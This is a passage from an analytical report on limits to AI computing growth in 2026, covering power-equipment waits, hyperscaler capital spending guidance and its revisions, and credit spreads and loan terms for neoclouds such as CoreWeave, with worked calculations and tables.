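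Delays are common, but few public reports identify a turbine or transformer as the cause, even in better-documented cases. The empty data centers in Santa Clara were waiting for the local utility to upgrade its system. In November 2025 CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because another company was late in finishing a data center. Patel, who doubts that power will limit AI, says delayed buildings have kept several cloud companies from delivering all the computing they promised.

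Patel argues that developers can avoid the longest waits by accepting less efficient equipment. Only three companies dominate the market for the most efficient large gas plants, which use a turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. But Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can buy piston engines, ship engines, fuel cells or turbines based on aircraft engines, or they can combine solar panels with batteries. A Microsoft data center in New Jersey, for example, will run on ship engines. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to use power generated on site.

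Batteries could also free up power on the existing grid. Utilities size the grid for a few hours of extreme demand each year. Patel estimates that covering those hours with batteries and backup plants would free up about 20 percent of US capacity, or 200 GW, but concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

Sales data support part of this argument. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aircraft-derived turbines in the second quarter of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Strazik says customers use these smaller turbines to start early and plan to keep them as backup, in place of diesel generators, once the large turbines are running. GE Vernova sells both kinds, so it has a commercial interest in this plan.

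A rush to buy substitutes such as engines could create a new queue for them. Local opposition can also slow on-site generation. ServerNews links to a report that SpaceXAI faces a new court case about gas turbines and a possible $6.1 million fine over its Mississippi data center. The fine would equal about five hours' rent on a gigawatt of computing, but a court order to turn off the turbines would be much more serious.

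Labor may be the strongest objection, and Patel calls it a "humongous constraint". A 1.2 GW data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects builders to save labor by assembling more of each data center in Asian factories.

### What an earlier start is worth

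Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B used about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, which costs 14 cents an hour at the electricity price in Epoch AI's model. Doubling that price would add only about 10 percent to the chip's hourly cost, slightly more than in Patel's estimate.

Whether an early start is worth this premium depends on whether the developer has already bought the chips. In an illustrative case, a company can open a data center with 1 GW of IT power now, using its own engines, or wait a year for a cheaper supply. It needs 1.5 GW of engines to cover cooling and breakdowns. Patel puts efficient gas plants at about $1,500 per kilowatt and the alternatives at up to $3,500, so the engines cost an extra $3 billion. If their power also costs $30 more per megawatt-hour for ten years, the premium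 rises by $2.6 billion to $5.6 billion before interest.

The extra year of computing brings in $10 billion in rent, the low end of the range in Patel's interview. The other costs come from Epoch AI's model.

| Billions of dollars | Chips already bought | Chips not yet bought |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the extra year | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary electricity | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Chips, buildings and other costs for the year | 0 | −7.9 |
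| Premium for engines and their power | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Net gain | 3.8 | −4.1 |

A company with idle chips should clearly buy the engines. A company that can postpone its chip purchases should wait unless rent exceeds about $14 billion per gigawatt. Some of the five-year contracts companies reported in 2026 were above that level, and others were below it.

The premium may be smaller than in this example. In 2025 the chief executive of NextEra, a large US power company, put the cost of a new gas plant at about $2,400 per kilowatt. Using that figure instead of $1,500 lowers the break-even rent to just under $13 billion. A company that used the engines for only a year or two before switching to the grid would also save most of the extra running cost. A frontier developer may value an early start far above the market rent if it expects to release a better model before its rivals. Patel's conclusion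 is therefore convincing for the richest developers, but less so for a neocloud that depends on ordinary rents.

### Announced dates and finished sites

If equipment shortages were holding back the largest sites, their opening dates should slip. Epoch AI's satellite records offer an independent check on company announcements, because the images show buildings, cooling equipment and substations as they are built.

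Colossus 2 reached 1 GW of facility power at most about four months later than Epoch AI expected. In November 2025 Epoch forecast that the site would reach this level in February 2026. By mid-June it had 946 MW for computing, or roughly 1.1 to 1.3 GW including cooling and losses. The site used gas turbines, so its speed supports Patel's argument about substitutes but is weak evidence of how long a grid connection would have taken.

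The wider data also show no obvious slowdown. GE Vernova's total under contract more than doubled in the year to June 2026, but the computing capacity of the largest single site kept doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI. However, computing capacity can grow faster than the power supply because newer chips deliver more computing per megawatt.

These records overrepresent well-funded projects. A company that can't get a transformer may never start building, so its project has no opening date to measure. Satellite images also can't show why work has stopped or whether the servers in a finished building are running. A better test would compare the first announced opening date with the actual one for every site above a certain size, including abandoned ones.

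### Why waits fall last

A quoted wait can keep growing long after demand starts to weaken. GE Vernova ships about 5 GW a quarter, so the total it has agreed to supply but not yet shipped rises whenever it signs more than that. New agreements fell 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the total still grew by 6 GW and the company sold slots for 2032. Even if new agreements fell to 4 GW a quarter, the total would shrink by only 1 GW a quarter, or less than 1 percent.

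When electricity prices began to fall at the end of the American gas boom around 2000, turbine makers' order books still looked full because power companies had reserved turbines years ahead. Waiting times shortened only after customers cancelled orders.

New agreements give an earlier warning than waiting times, and GE Vernova reports them within about four weeks of the end of each quarter. But they are so erratic that one weak quarter is poor evidence of a change in trend. They doubled in late 2025, and the company's forecast of at least 130 GW under contract by the end of 2026 implies a recovery to about 13 GW in the fourth quarter.

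Cancellations would be stronger evidence, and anyone can estimate them from the published totals. GE Vernova began the third quarter with 116 GW under contract, signed 11 GW and shipped 5 GW, which would leave 122 GW without cancellations. It reported 122 GW, so few customers can have cancelled.

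## Capital spending guidance

Large technology companies regularly tell investors how much they expect to spend on buildings and equipment, usually for the current year. This capital expenditure (capex) guidance covers the spending that funds much of the world's AI computing. Microsoft lowered its guidance twice in 2026 for reasons other than a lack of money, so a cut does not necessarily show that capital is running short.

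### What the figure includes

Leases cause much of the confusion in capital spending guidance. A finance lease is similar to buying in installments, and a company adds its full value to capex when the lease starts. An operating lease is more like ordinary rent and stays out of capex. A lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and companies often set the threshold at 75 percent. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended the assumed life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years and lowered its guidance for the year from $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its investment plans had not changed. A 12-year lease covers 80 percent of a 15-year life but only 48 percent of a 25-year life, so it would no longer count toward capex after the change.

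Guidance also leaves out what partners spend. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The other owners' share is about $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent on the sites in 2028 and 2029. Adding up capex across companies, on the other hand, can count the same chips twice, because a neocloud includes the chips it buys and a hyperscaler that takes them on a finance lease includes them too.

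Some capital spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex rose by about $24 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Fitzgerald's figures imply that only about $8 billion of the increase came from its cloud business, AWS, and the rest from other parts of the company, which include warehouses and a delivery network.

Fiscal years differ too. Microsoft's runs from July to June, so when its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, predicted faster spending in the second half of fiscal 2027, she meant January to June 2027. The $175 billion figure was for calendar year 2026.

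### From spending to computing power

Companies spend on buildings well before they spend on the servers inside them. The illustrative schedule below uses Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion for one gigawatt of server power.

| Year | Site, building and power equipment | Servers and networking | Working capacity at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $8 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | $30 billion | 1 GW |

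The company chooses the site in the first year, but spending nearly quadruples in the third. A single year's guidance therefore includes spending on both servers that will be running within months and buildings that may stay empty for two years. The split between the two is a better indicator of timing than the total. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35 percent into data centers.

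Microsoft's capex has shifted toward chips and other short-lived equipment, which made up about half of the total in July–September 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025) and about three-quarters a year later. Over the same period, quarterly spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion, which may mean Microsoft was filling buildings faster than it was starting new ones. But the July accounting change also removed some building leases from the total, so the fall is weak evidence of a slowdown in construction.

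### The revisions of 2026

The table uses Fitzgerald's compilation, in billions of dollars. The October figures for Amazon and Alphabet match statements on their earnings calls, and the $175 billion for Microsoft matches its July transcript. The January figure for Microsoft is Fitzgerald's estimate.

| Company | January guidance | July guidance | October guidance | Spent, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
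| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

Comparing only January with October shows four companies raising their plans but misses a slight decline after July, all of it at Microsoft. The table also omits Microsoft's highest figure, the $190 billion it announced in April.

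### Why Microsoft cut its guidance

Microsoft had expected to spend over $50 billion between July and September but spent $45.2 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hood blamed delays in computing capacity from outside suppliers. A late delivery lowers capex because Microsoft records a finance lease only when it begins. If a neocloud delivers a cluster in January instead of September, the lease's full value moves into the next calendar year.

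| Date | 2026 guidance | On April's accounting | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $190 billion | $190 billion | |
| July | $175 billion | $190 billion | longer assumed life of buildings |
| October | $170 billion | about $185 billion | late outside capacity |

A change in accounting therefore explains $15 billion of the $20 billion drop. The remaining $5 billion would pay for only about 0.1 GW of capacity at Epoch AI's cost estimate, while Microsoft said it had added 1 GW between April and June.

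Microsoft did not appear to be short of money or customers. It generated $18.6 billion more cash in the quarter than it spent, and investors offered to buy several times as many of its new bonds as it planned to sell. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48 percent to $33.2 billion. Analysts had forecast $32.3 billion, according to *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026). Hood also said that demand still exceeded supply, and she expected the delayed capacity to arrive in the first half of 2027.

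The cause of the delays is less clear. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that Business Insider used satellite images to trace them to construction at the neoclouds' sites. One late supplier was IREN, which had agreed to provide Microsoft with servers in Texas for $9.7 billion over five years. 信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* cites reporting by The Information that IREN was under pressure from rising loan costs. If those costs delayed the work, Microsoft's computing was limited by a supplier's capital rather than its own.

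IREN said its expansion was fully funded and attributed the delay to a customer's design revision and to supplier scheduling, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN didn't name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment, so part of the delay may have been Microsoft's own choice.

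Microsoft may also have become less keen on such deals. 信報 cites a Bloomberg report that some senior executives regretted the neocloud contracts and that the company was leaving projects it considered risky. In October, Microsoft dropped a plan to rent a British data center from the neocloud Nscale after delays in connecting the site to the grid. The October cut strongly suggests that finished capacity was late, but it does little to show whether electricity, construction or suppliers' finances caused the delay. If the missing $5 billion doesn't appear in Microsoft's spending by mid-2027, a simple delay will seem a less likely explanation.

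### Higher prices without more computing

Higher prices can also raise guidance, even if a company buys no more equipment. When Microsoft announced its $190 billion guidance in April, it attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices. The same equipment and buildings would have cost about $165 billion at the old prices, so the increase added about 15 percent. Microsoft had also expected higher prices to add about $5 billion to its spending between April and June, roughly an eighth of the $41 billion it spent.

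An analyst can remove the effect of prices from a forecast:

growth in quantity = (1 + growth in spending) / (1 + growth in prices) − 1

If spending rises by 60 percent, as some analysts expect for 2027, the growth in what companies buy depends heavily on prices.

| Average rise in prices | Growth in quantity bought |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 15% | 39% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 0% |

Even the quantity is only a rough guide to computing power, because a newer chip can do more work for the same money. Microsoft said in July its own Maia 200 chip delivered 30 percent more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its data centers. The price effect is especially important to watch in 2027, when memory could take up most of the largest cloud companies' spending. In October, Hood listed higher memory and storage costs among the reasons Microsoft's spending would accelerate, according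 to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*.

Few companies separate price from quantity in their guidance as Microsoft did in April. Without that breakdown, an increase in guidance could equally mean that a company plans to buy more computing or that it expects to pay more because components are scarce.

### Cash flow and contracted revenue

Comparing capex with operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in, shows how far the company can pay for its plans without outside money. Between April and June 2026, Microsoft's capex was $41 billion, or 74 percent of its $55.4 billion operating cash flow. It paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment, which left $19.6 billion in free cash flow. Finance leases don't reduce free cash flow when they begin, so it can look healthy while a company takes on large future payments.

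The table's figures for free cash flow and backlog (contracted future revenue) come from 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026). The last column divides backlog by the midpoint of 2026 guidance.

| Company | Free cash flow | Period | Backlog | Backlog / 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$42.4 billion | year to September | $578 billion (AWS) | 2.6 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | July–September | $561 billion (Google Cloud) | 2.8 |
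| Meta | −$2.1 billion | July–September | no figure | no figure |
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | July–September | $677 billion (all commercial products) | 4.0 |

Amazon's free cash flow had been positive a year earlier. Alphabet's was negative for the second quarter in a row, and Meta's was negative for the first time since 2012. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined 12-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Heavy capex was the main reason, but Alphabet's result also included a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its AI chips to sell.

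A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep growing, so its plans depend more on what investors will accept. That doesn't necessarily mean capital limits its AI training. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan," and the company kept its guidance unchanged. Meta has created a class of non-voting shares that could in theory raise about $700 billion. This makes a later sale easier, but 钛媒体 reports no completed share sale by any of the four companies.

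A large backlog makes borrowing less risky because customers have already promised to pay for much of the new capacity. However, the ratio overstates how well Microsoft's spending is covered, because its backlog includes contracts for office software and other products that need little new computing. Backlogs also depend on a few AI developers. Microsoft's backlog grew 84 percent in the year to June 2026, but only 25 percent without OpenAI. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft equal about 15 percent of the three companies' combined backlog. If investors stopped funding these developers, the hyperscalers might not receive revenue they had counted on.

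### How accurate guidance has been

Microsoft's quarterly record shows errors in both directions.

| Quarter | Guided | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | about $30 billion | $34.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | over $40 billion | $41.0 billion |
| July–September 2026 | over $50 billion | $45.2 billion |

The start dates of a few large leases can explain misses of this size, so a single quarter is weak evidence that plans have changed. Analysts' forecasts have also missed. Microsoft spent less that autumn than they had forecast, while Amazon's purchases of property and equipment were more than 30 percent above their forecasts.

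Annual guidance for 2026 mostly turned out too low. Between January and October, Amazon raised its figure by 10 percent, Alphabet raised its midpoint by 11 percent, and Meta raised its midpoint by 12 percent. Higher component prices may explain much of these increases, so the companies may have predicted how much they would buy better than how much they would spend.

Comparing guidance with spending so far can show when a company is likely to miss its forecast. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its range, at least 40 percent more than in the third. Alphabet would need to spend $63 billion to $73 billion. Amazon will probably exceed its guidance of $220 billion unless it slows its spending abruptly. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies implies that Amazon had already spent at least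 $177 billion, including $78.7 billion in the third quarter, which leaves at most $43 billion for the fourth. Fitzgerald includes finance leases and Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, but the difference was small in the third quarter.

### Forecasts for 2027

In October 2026 the companies mostly described their 2027 spending without giving figures. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total, about 37 percent more than in 2026, unless the industry deliberately slows AI development. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese companies will spend over $1.5 trillion, 60 percent more than its $957 billion estimate for 2026. If the four American companies' spending also grew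 by 60 percent, it would reach nearly $1.2 trillion.

TrendForce had earlier forecast growth of 50 percent. Such revisions would be more useful if they separated extra equipment from higher prices. The forecasts also assume that suppliers can deliver. If buildings are finished late or chips arrive late, 2027 spending will fall short of the forecasts even if every company has the money, and the shortfall will add to 2028 spending.

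Companies can also change their spending plans. Hood told analysts in July that if demand weakened, Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, its largest expense, and postpone much of its construction. A forecast for late 2027 therefore depends on the next year of revenue. Binding contracts are firmer evidence. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not started. Together these are more than five times its 2026 capex, but they cover several years and include energy and inventory, so they don't provide a capex forecast for any one year.

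### How early and how reliable

Guidance gives the most warning about future demand for chips and power. An increase announced in January can lead to server orders within months and to new data centers one to three years later. But guidance is a late signal of physical delays. Microsoft's suppliers missed deliveries between July and September, but investors did not learn how much this had reduced spending until October 28. Satellite images of the sites could have shown unfinished buildings earlier.

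Reported spending is much more reliable than the reasons companies give for changing their plans. Executives would rather blame late suppliers than weak demand, so when they blame suppliers, other figures need to support the explanation. Strong Azure growth and positive free cash flow supported Microsoft's explanation for its cut. A similar cut at a company with slowing cloud revenue, negative free cash flow and chips available for delivery would be much stronger evidence that demand or capital had become the limit.

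## Credit spreads and loan terms

The largest hyperscalers can pay for much of their equipment out of their own revenue, but neoclouds and data center builders depend on lenders. A worried lender can charge more interest or lend less. Bond prices are published every day, but the amount that lenders will advance against a set of chips usually stays in private contracts. Outsiders therefore know much more about the cost of AI credit than about how much is available.

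### Who borrows, and against what

Hyperscalers mostly sell ordinary bonds, which they repay from the whole company's income. By August 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had sold more than $200 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds that year (bonds from the borrowers that rating agencies consider most likely to repay), according to Bloomberg data in 华尔街见闻's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”* (2026). Highly rated technology companies had sold about $13 billion in the same period of 2025.

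Neoclouds have lower credit ratings and pay more to borrow. They also borrow against their chips, often from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying publicly traded bonds. Other projects borrow through a separate company that owns a single data center and repays its debt from the tenant's rent.

| Form of borrowing | Lender's main protection | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
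| Hyperscaler bond | income of the whole company | Amazon, $25 billion in July |
| Neocloud bond | income left after secured lenders are paid | CoreWeave, at a yield of 9.675% in June |
| Loan secured on chips | customer contracts and the chips | Lambda, $1.0 billion at 6.78% in October |
| Company that owns one data center | rent from the tenant | a Meta project, $12.5 billion |

A neocloud can borrow cheaply if investment-grade customers have already agreed to use the servers it is financing. Lambda's loan pays for servers with two such customers, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026), and Moody's rated the loan Baa1, which is investment grade. Two weeks after the loan closed, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than twice as much. An analyst who followed only CoreWeave's bonds would have overestimated the cost of financing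 a cluster with customers like Lambda's.

### What a credit default swap measures

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the company defaults, the seller covers the loss on the bonds. Traders quote the yearly fee, called the spread, in basis points. At a spread of 288 basis points, insuring $100 of bonds costs $2.88 a year.

Commentators often convert a spread into a probability of default:

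P = 1 − e^(−s × t / (1 − R))

where s is the spread, t the number of years and R the share of their money that lenders would recover, which traders usually assume to be 40 percent. A five-year spread of 1,314 basis points gives a probability of about 67 percent. Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, reports nearly the same figure for CoreWeave. If lenders would recover only 20 percent, the same spread implies 56 percent.

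These probabilities are too high to use as forecasts. By the same formula, a spread of 288 basis points implies a 21 percent chance that Oracle will default within five years, but even in the lowest investment-grade category, only around 2 percent of companies have historically defaulted in that time. Sellers of protection charge more than the loss they expect because defaults tend to come when their other investments are also doing badly. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) also cautions that wider spreads do not imply an imminent default.

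Thin trading can exaggerate moves in credit spreads. Only a few AI companies have credit default swaps that trade regularly, and few dealers are willing to sell protection on them. If several banks that have lent to CoreWeave decide to insure their loans in the same week, the spread may have to jump to attract a seller, even if nobody has learned anything new about the company. *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that in October 2026 investors were buying swaps on CoreWeave and Oracle for protection.

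Investors can buy swaps before they lend more. Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) suggested that the surge in swap trading in late 2025 might have come from investors who planned to increase their AI lending and wanted a hedge. The investor Paul Kedrosky attributed spreads at the time to hedging and thought only a much larger rise would signal real stress.

### Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026

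A much larger rise came in October 2026. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) reported on October 15 that Oracle's five-year swap had reached a record 288 basis points, the AI investor SoftBank's had reached 424, and CoreWeave's had passed 1,000. Swaps on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also set records, at much lower levels.

| Date | Oracle | CoreWeave |
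|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | swap at 80, a two-year high | |
| June 2026 | | new bonds yield 9.675% |
| July 2026 | swap at a record | |
| October 15, 2026 | swap at 288, a new record | swap above 1,000; 2032 bond at 77 cents on the dollar |
| November 6, 2026 | | 2032 bond yields over 16% |
| November 25, 2026 | | swap at a record 1,314 |

The November 6 yield comes from CNBC, cited in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). Prior published the last figure in a less established outlet, so it deserves less weight than the Reuters and CNBC figures.

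Published figures for CoreWeave's credit default swap spread differed even within a single week. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report of a peak above 1,140 basis points and a later level near 1,038. *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report of about 1,200. An S&P Global analyst told CNBC that a spread of 1,000 or more is generally a sign of distress.

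The bond market offers a check on whether thin trading caused the jump. CoreWeave's 2032 bond pays 9.625 percent interest on its face value. An investor who bought $100 of it for $77, with about six years left, would receive $9.63 a year in interest and gain an average of $3.83 a year by the time CoreWeave repaid the full $100. Dividing the sum by the average of the purchase price and the face value gives the approximate yield:

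(9.63 + 3.83) / 88.50 ≈ 15.2%

This matches the yield of about 15 percent in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). If safe bonds yielded around 4 percent, CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 1,100 basis points more, close to the price of its swap. Bondholders were as worried as swap traders, so thin trading in swaps can't explain most of the move.

CoreWeave replied that its $104 billion of contracted revenue could cover its debt commitments, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). That is about twice its debt, which was nearly $50 billion according to LSEG data. CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion at the end of June, and new borrowing and the treatment of leases may explain some of the difference. But the contracted revenue also has to cover running costs, and some of it depends on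 capacity that CoreWeave has yet to deliver. If the company needs new loans to build that capacity, expensive credit could reduce the revenue it is relying on to cover its debt.

Financing was still available in October. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, told Reuters that investors were comfortable financing projects further from completion but wanted more compensation. CoreWeave's spread is therefore strong evidence that its lenders feared default, and weaker evidence that they had no money for AI data centers.

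The cause of a rise also matters. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) linked Oracle's July record to worries that cheap Chinese models would make computing less profitable. If those worries are right, demand for Oracle's data centers will weaken, and extra funding would add little computing. CNBC connected the November rise in CoreWeave's yield to new political obstacles for data centers, which could hold back construction even if credit were cheap.

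### When lenders lend less

The advance rate is the share of an asset's value that a lender will lend against it. It determines how much equipment a company can buy with its own money:

equipment = own money / (1 − advance rate)

A company with $10 billion of its own can buy $50 billion of equipment if lenders advance 80 percent of the price, but only $20 billion if they advance 50 percent.

| Advance rate | Own money | Loan | Equipment |
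|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| 65% | $10 billion | $19 billion | $29 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |

A fall from 80 to 50 percent therefore cuts purchases by 60 percent, even if the interest rate stays the same. Raising the interest rate from 10 to 15 percent would add $2 billion a year to the cost of the $40 billion loan. That would reduce profits, but the company could still buy all the equipment if its customers paid enough.

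Higher interest rates can also reduce the amount lent. Lenders often require a project's income to exceed its loan payments by some margin, say 25 percent. Suppose that rule allows a five-year loan of 80 percent of the equipment's value at 7 percent interest. At 15 percent, the same yearly payments support a loan of only about 65 percent, so a company with $10 billion of its own money could buy $29 billion of equipment instead of $50 billion. A jump in yields like CoreWeave's would affect purchases much more through this rule than through higher interest payments alone.

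Lenders rarely publish advance rates, so reports that they fell in 2026 are hard to verify. Lenders' demands for more protection are better documented. In August, Nvidia and several financiers, including Blackstone, Apollo and KKR, announced a plan for $500 billion of financing based on chip-backed loans. Nvidia said that in some deals it would guarantee no more than 25 percent of the chips' residual value, meaning their worth when the financing ends. Some lenders wanted stronger guarantees, according to a Reuters report carried by Gulf Times, *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Three bankers said Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal, or find investment-grade customers whose payments would cover the debt.

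The disagreement is about how long chips will earn money. Nvidia calls its computing hardware durable and says its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management called Wall Street "much more conservative". The bankers said the market was not yet ready to treat chips like aircraft, which airlines have leased for decades and which have an established resale market.

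Lenders also have practical reasons to doubt the value of a cluster they might have to take over. Under a $5 billion loan from 2025, xAI's lenders can seize its Colossus cluster of 200,000 processors and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, points out that about 9 percent of data center GPUs fail each year and that a cluster's value depends partly on the engineers who know how to run it. Those engineers might leave after a default. Rents would probably be low too, because falling rents are one of the most likely reasons for a neocloud to default.

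Guarantees make interest rates harder to interpret. If Nvidia promises to cover more of a lender's losses, the rate on a loan can fall even while the lender's opinion of the chips gets worse. Reuters' sources said that tens of billions of dollars of loans in preparation would probably have strong guarantees and customer contracts. When those loans close, they will be evidence that lenders trust Nvidia and its customers, but not much evidence of how much lenders would lend against chips alone.

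### AI stress or a general rise in rates

Borrowing can become more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI. According to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September 2026 as investors were growing more skeptical of AI debt. An analyst can separate the effects of these two changes by comparing yields on safe bonds, ordinary companies' bonds and AI companies' bonds.

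| Cause | Yield on safe bonds | Spreads of non-AI companies | Spreads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rise in rates | rises | little change | little change |
| General credit stress | often falls | widen | widen |
| AI credit stress | little change | little change | widen |

In September 2026, the evidence suggested that AI-related companies faced higher borrowing costs for reasons specific to AI, beyond the general rise in interest rates. Goldman Sachs put the average spread for AI-related issuers at about 115 basis points, while the average for the wider investment-grade market was 78 and spreads outside AI were near historic lows, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report. The two averages come from different data providers and may cover bonds of different maturities, so the gap of 37 basis points is approximate. CoreWeave's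 yield rose by more than five percentage points between June and October, far more than Federal Reserve policy could explain.

A bond's price alone can mislead because it also depends on interest rates. Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025) reported in November that a 30-year Oracle bond was trading at 65 cents on the dollar. But it had fallen only about 8 percent since October, so it was worth about 71 cents before the sell-off. Most of the discount was therefore older, and probably reflected the general rise in interest rates since Oracle sold the bond.

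The concession, which is the extra yield a company must offer on new bonds compared with its existing ones, is a better measure of how hard it is to raise money. If a company's existing bonds yield 5 percent and it has to offer 5.15 percent on new ones, the concession is 15 basis points. Comparing the company's own bonds on the same day cancels out general interest rates and most of its default risk. Alphabet had to offer a large concession in August. A few weeks later the insurance broker Aon, which has little to do with AI, received $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds, and its bankers could lower the yield.

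Investors told Reuters that they were running out of room for more hyperscaler debt, though they didn't expect hyperscalers to default. Many funds limit how much they can lend to any one company. Loren Moran of Wellington Management said that some were close to those limits once they counted the debt of separate data center companies that a hyperscaler backs. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60 percent more than in 2026. A fund at its limit can't buy more of a company's debt at any yield, so funds nearing their limits are a more direct sign of scarce capital than a swap spread is.

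An extra 37 basis points on all the debt hyperscalers were expected to issue in 2026 would cost them about $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the more than $700 billion the four largest planned to spend on buildings and equipment. Weaker borrowers had more trouble, so a project Meta needed could struggle to borrow even when Meta itself could borrow easily. CleanSpark, which is building a data center for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

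About two-thirds of new investment-grade bonds normally gain value relative to safe bonds within days of being sold, but the spread on Amazon's 10-year bonds widened by up to 7 basis points after its July sale. Bankers can make a sale look better by allotting more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers, which tend to hold on to them, as they did when BlackRock raised money for the Meta project. The spread soon narrowed, but BlackRock had paid a larger concession to attract those buyers, 华尔街见闻 reports. Prices after the sale would, on their own, have made credit seem easier than it was.

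### Do spreads predict investment?

*Investment and the Cost of Capital*, a 2007 paper by Simon Gilchrist and Egon Zakrajšek, used the bond yields of several hundred US companies to estimate each one's cost of capital. When that cost rose by one percentage point, a company's yearly investment fell by 0.5 to 0.75 percent of its capital stock. Most of the companies were established manufacturers and service businesses. AI companies may cut investment less if they expect a better model to earn far more than the extra interest.

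In their 2012 paper, *Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations*, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek compared companies' bonds with hypothetical government bonds that made the same payments, using data from 1973 to 2010. They then estimated how much of each spread the company's own default risk could explain. The remainder, which they called the excess bond premium, accounted for most of the spread's power to predict the economy. They interpreted a rise in this premium as a fall in the financial sector's willingness to bear risk.

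This distinction is useful for AI debt. Almost nobody expects Alphabet to default, so a wider spread on its debt is mostly excess premium, and may be a better indicator of the supply of funds than the far larger rise in CoreWeave's spread. But the method needs many companies and decades of data, and AI has only a handful of large borrowers, so nobody can yet calculate a reliable premium for the sector.

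Spreads have also given false alarms. They jumped in autumn 1998, after Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, but US business investment kept growing for about two more years. They widened again in 2015 and early 2016 without a recession. That stress centered on oil and gas companies, whose investment in drilling collapsed. Falling oil prices caused both the stress and the drilling cuts, so cheaper credit would probably not have restored much of the drilling. Weak demand for computing could likewise widen spreads for AI borrowers and reduce their investment.

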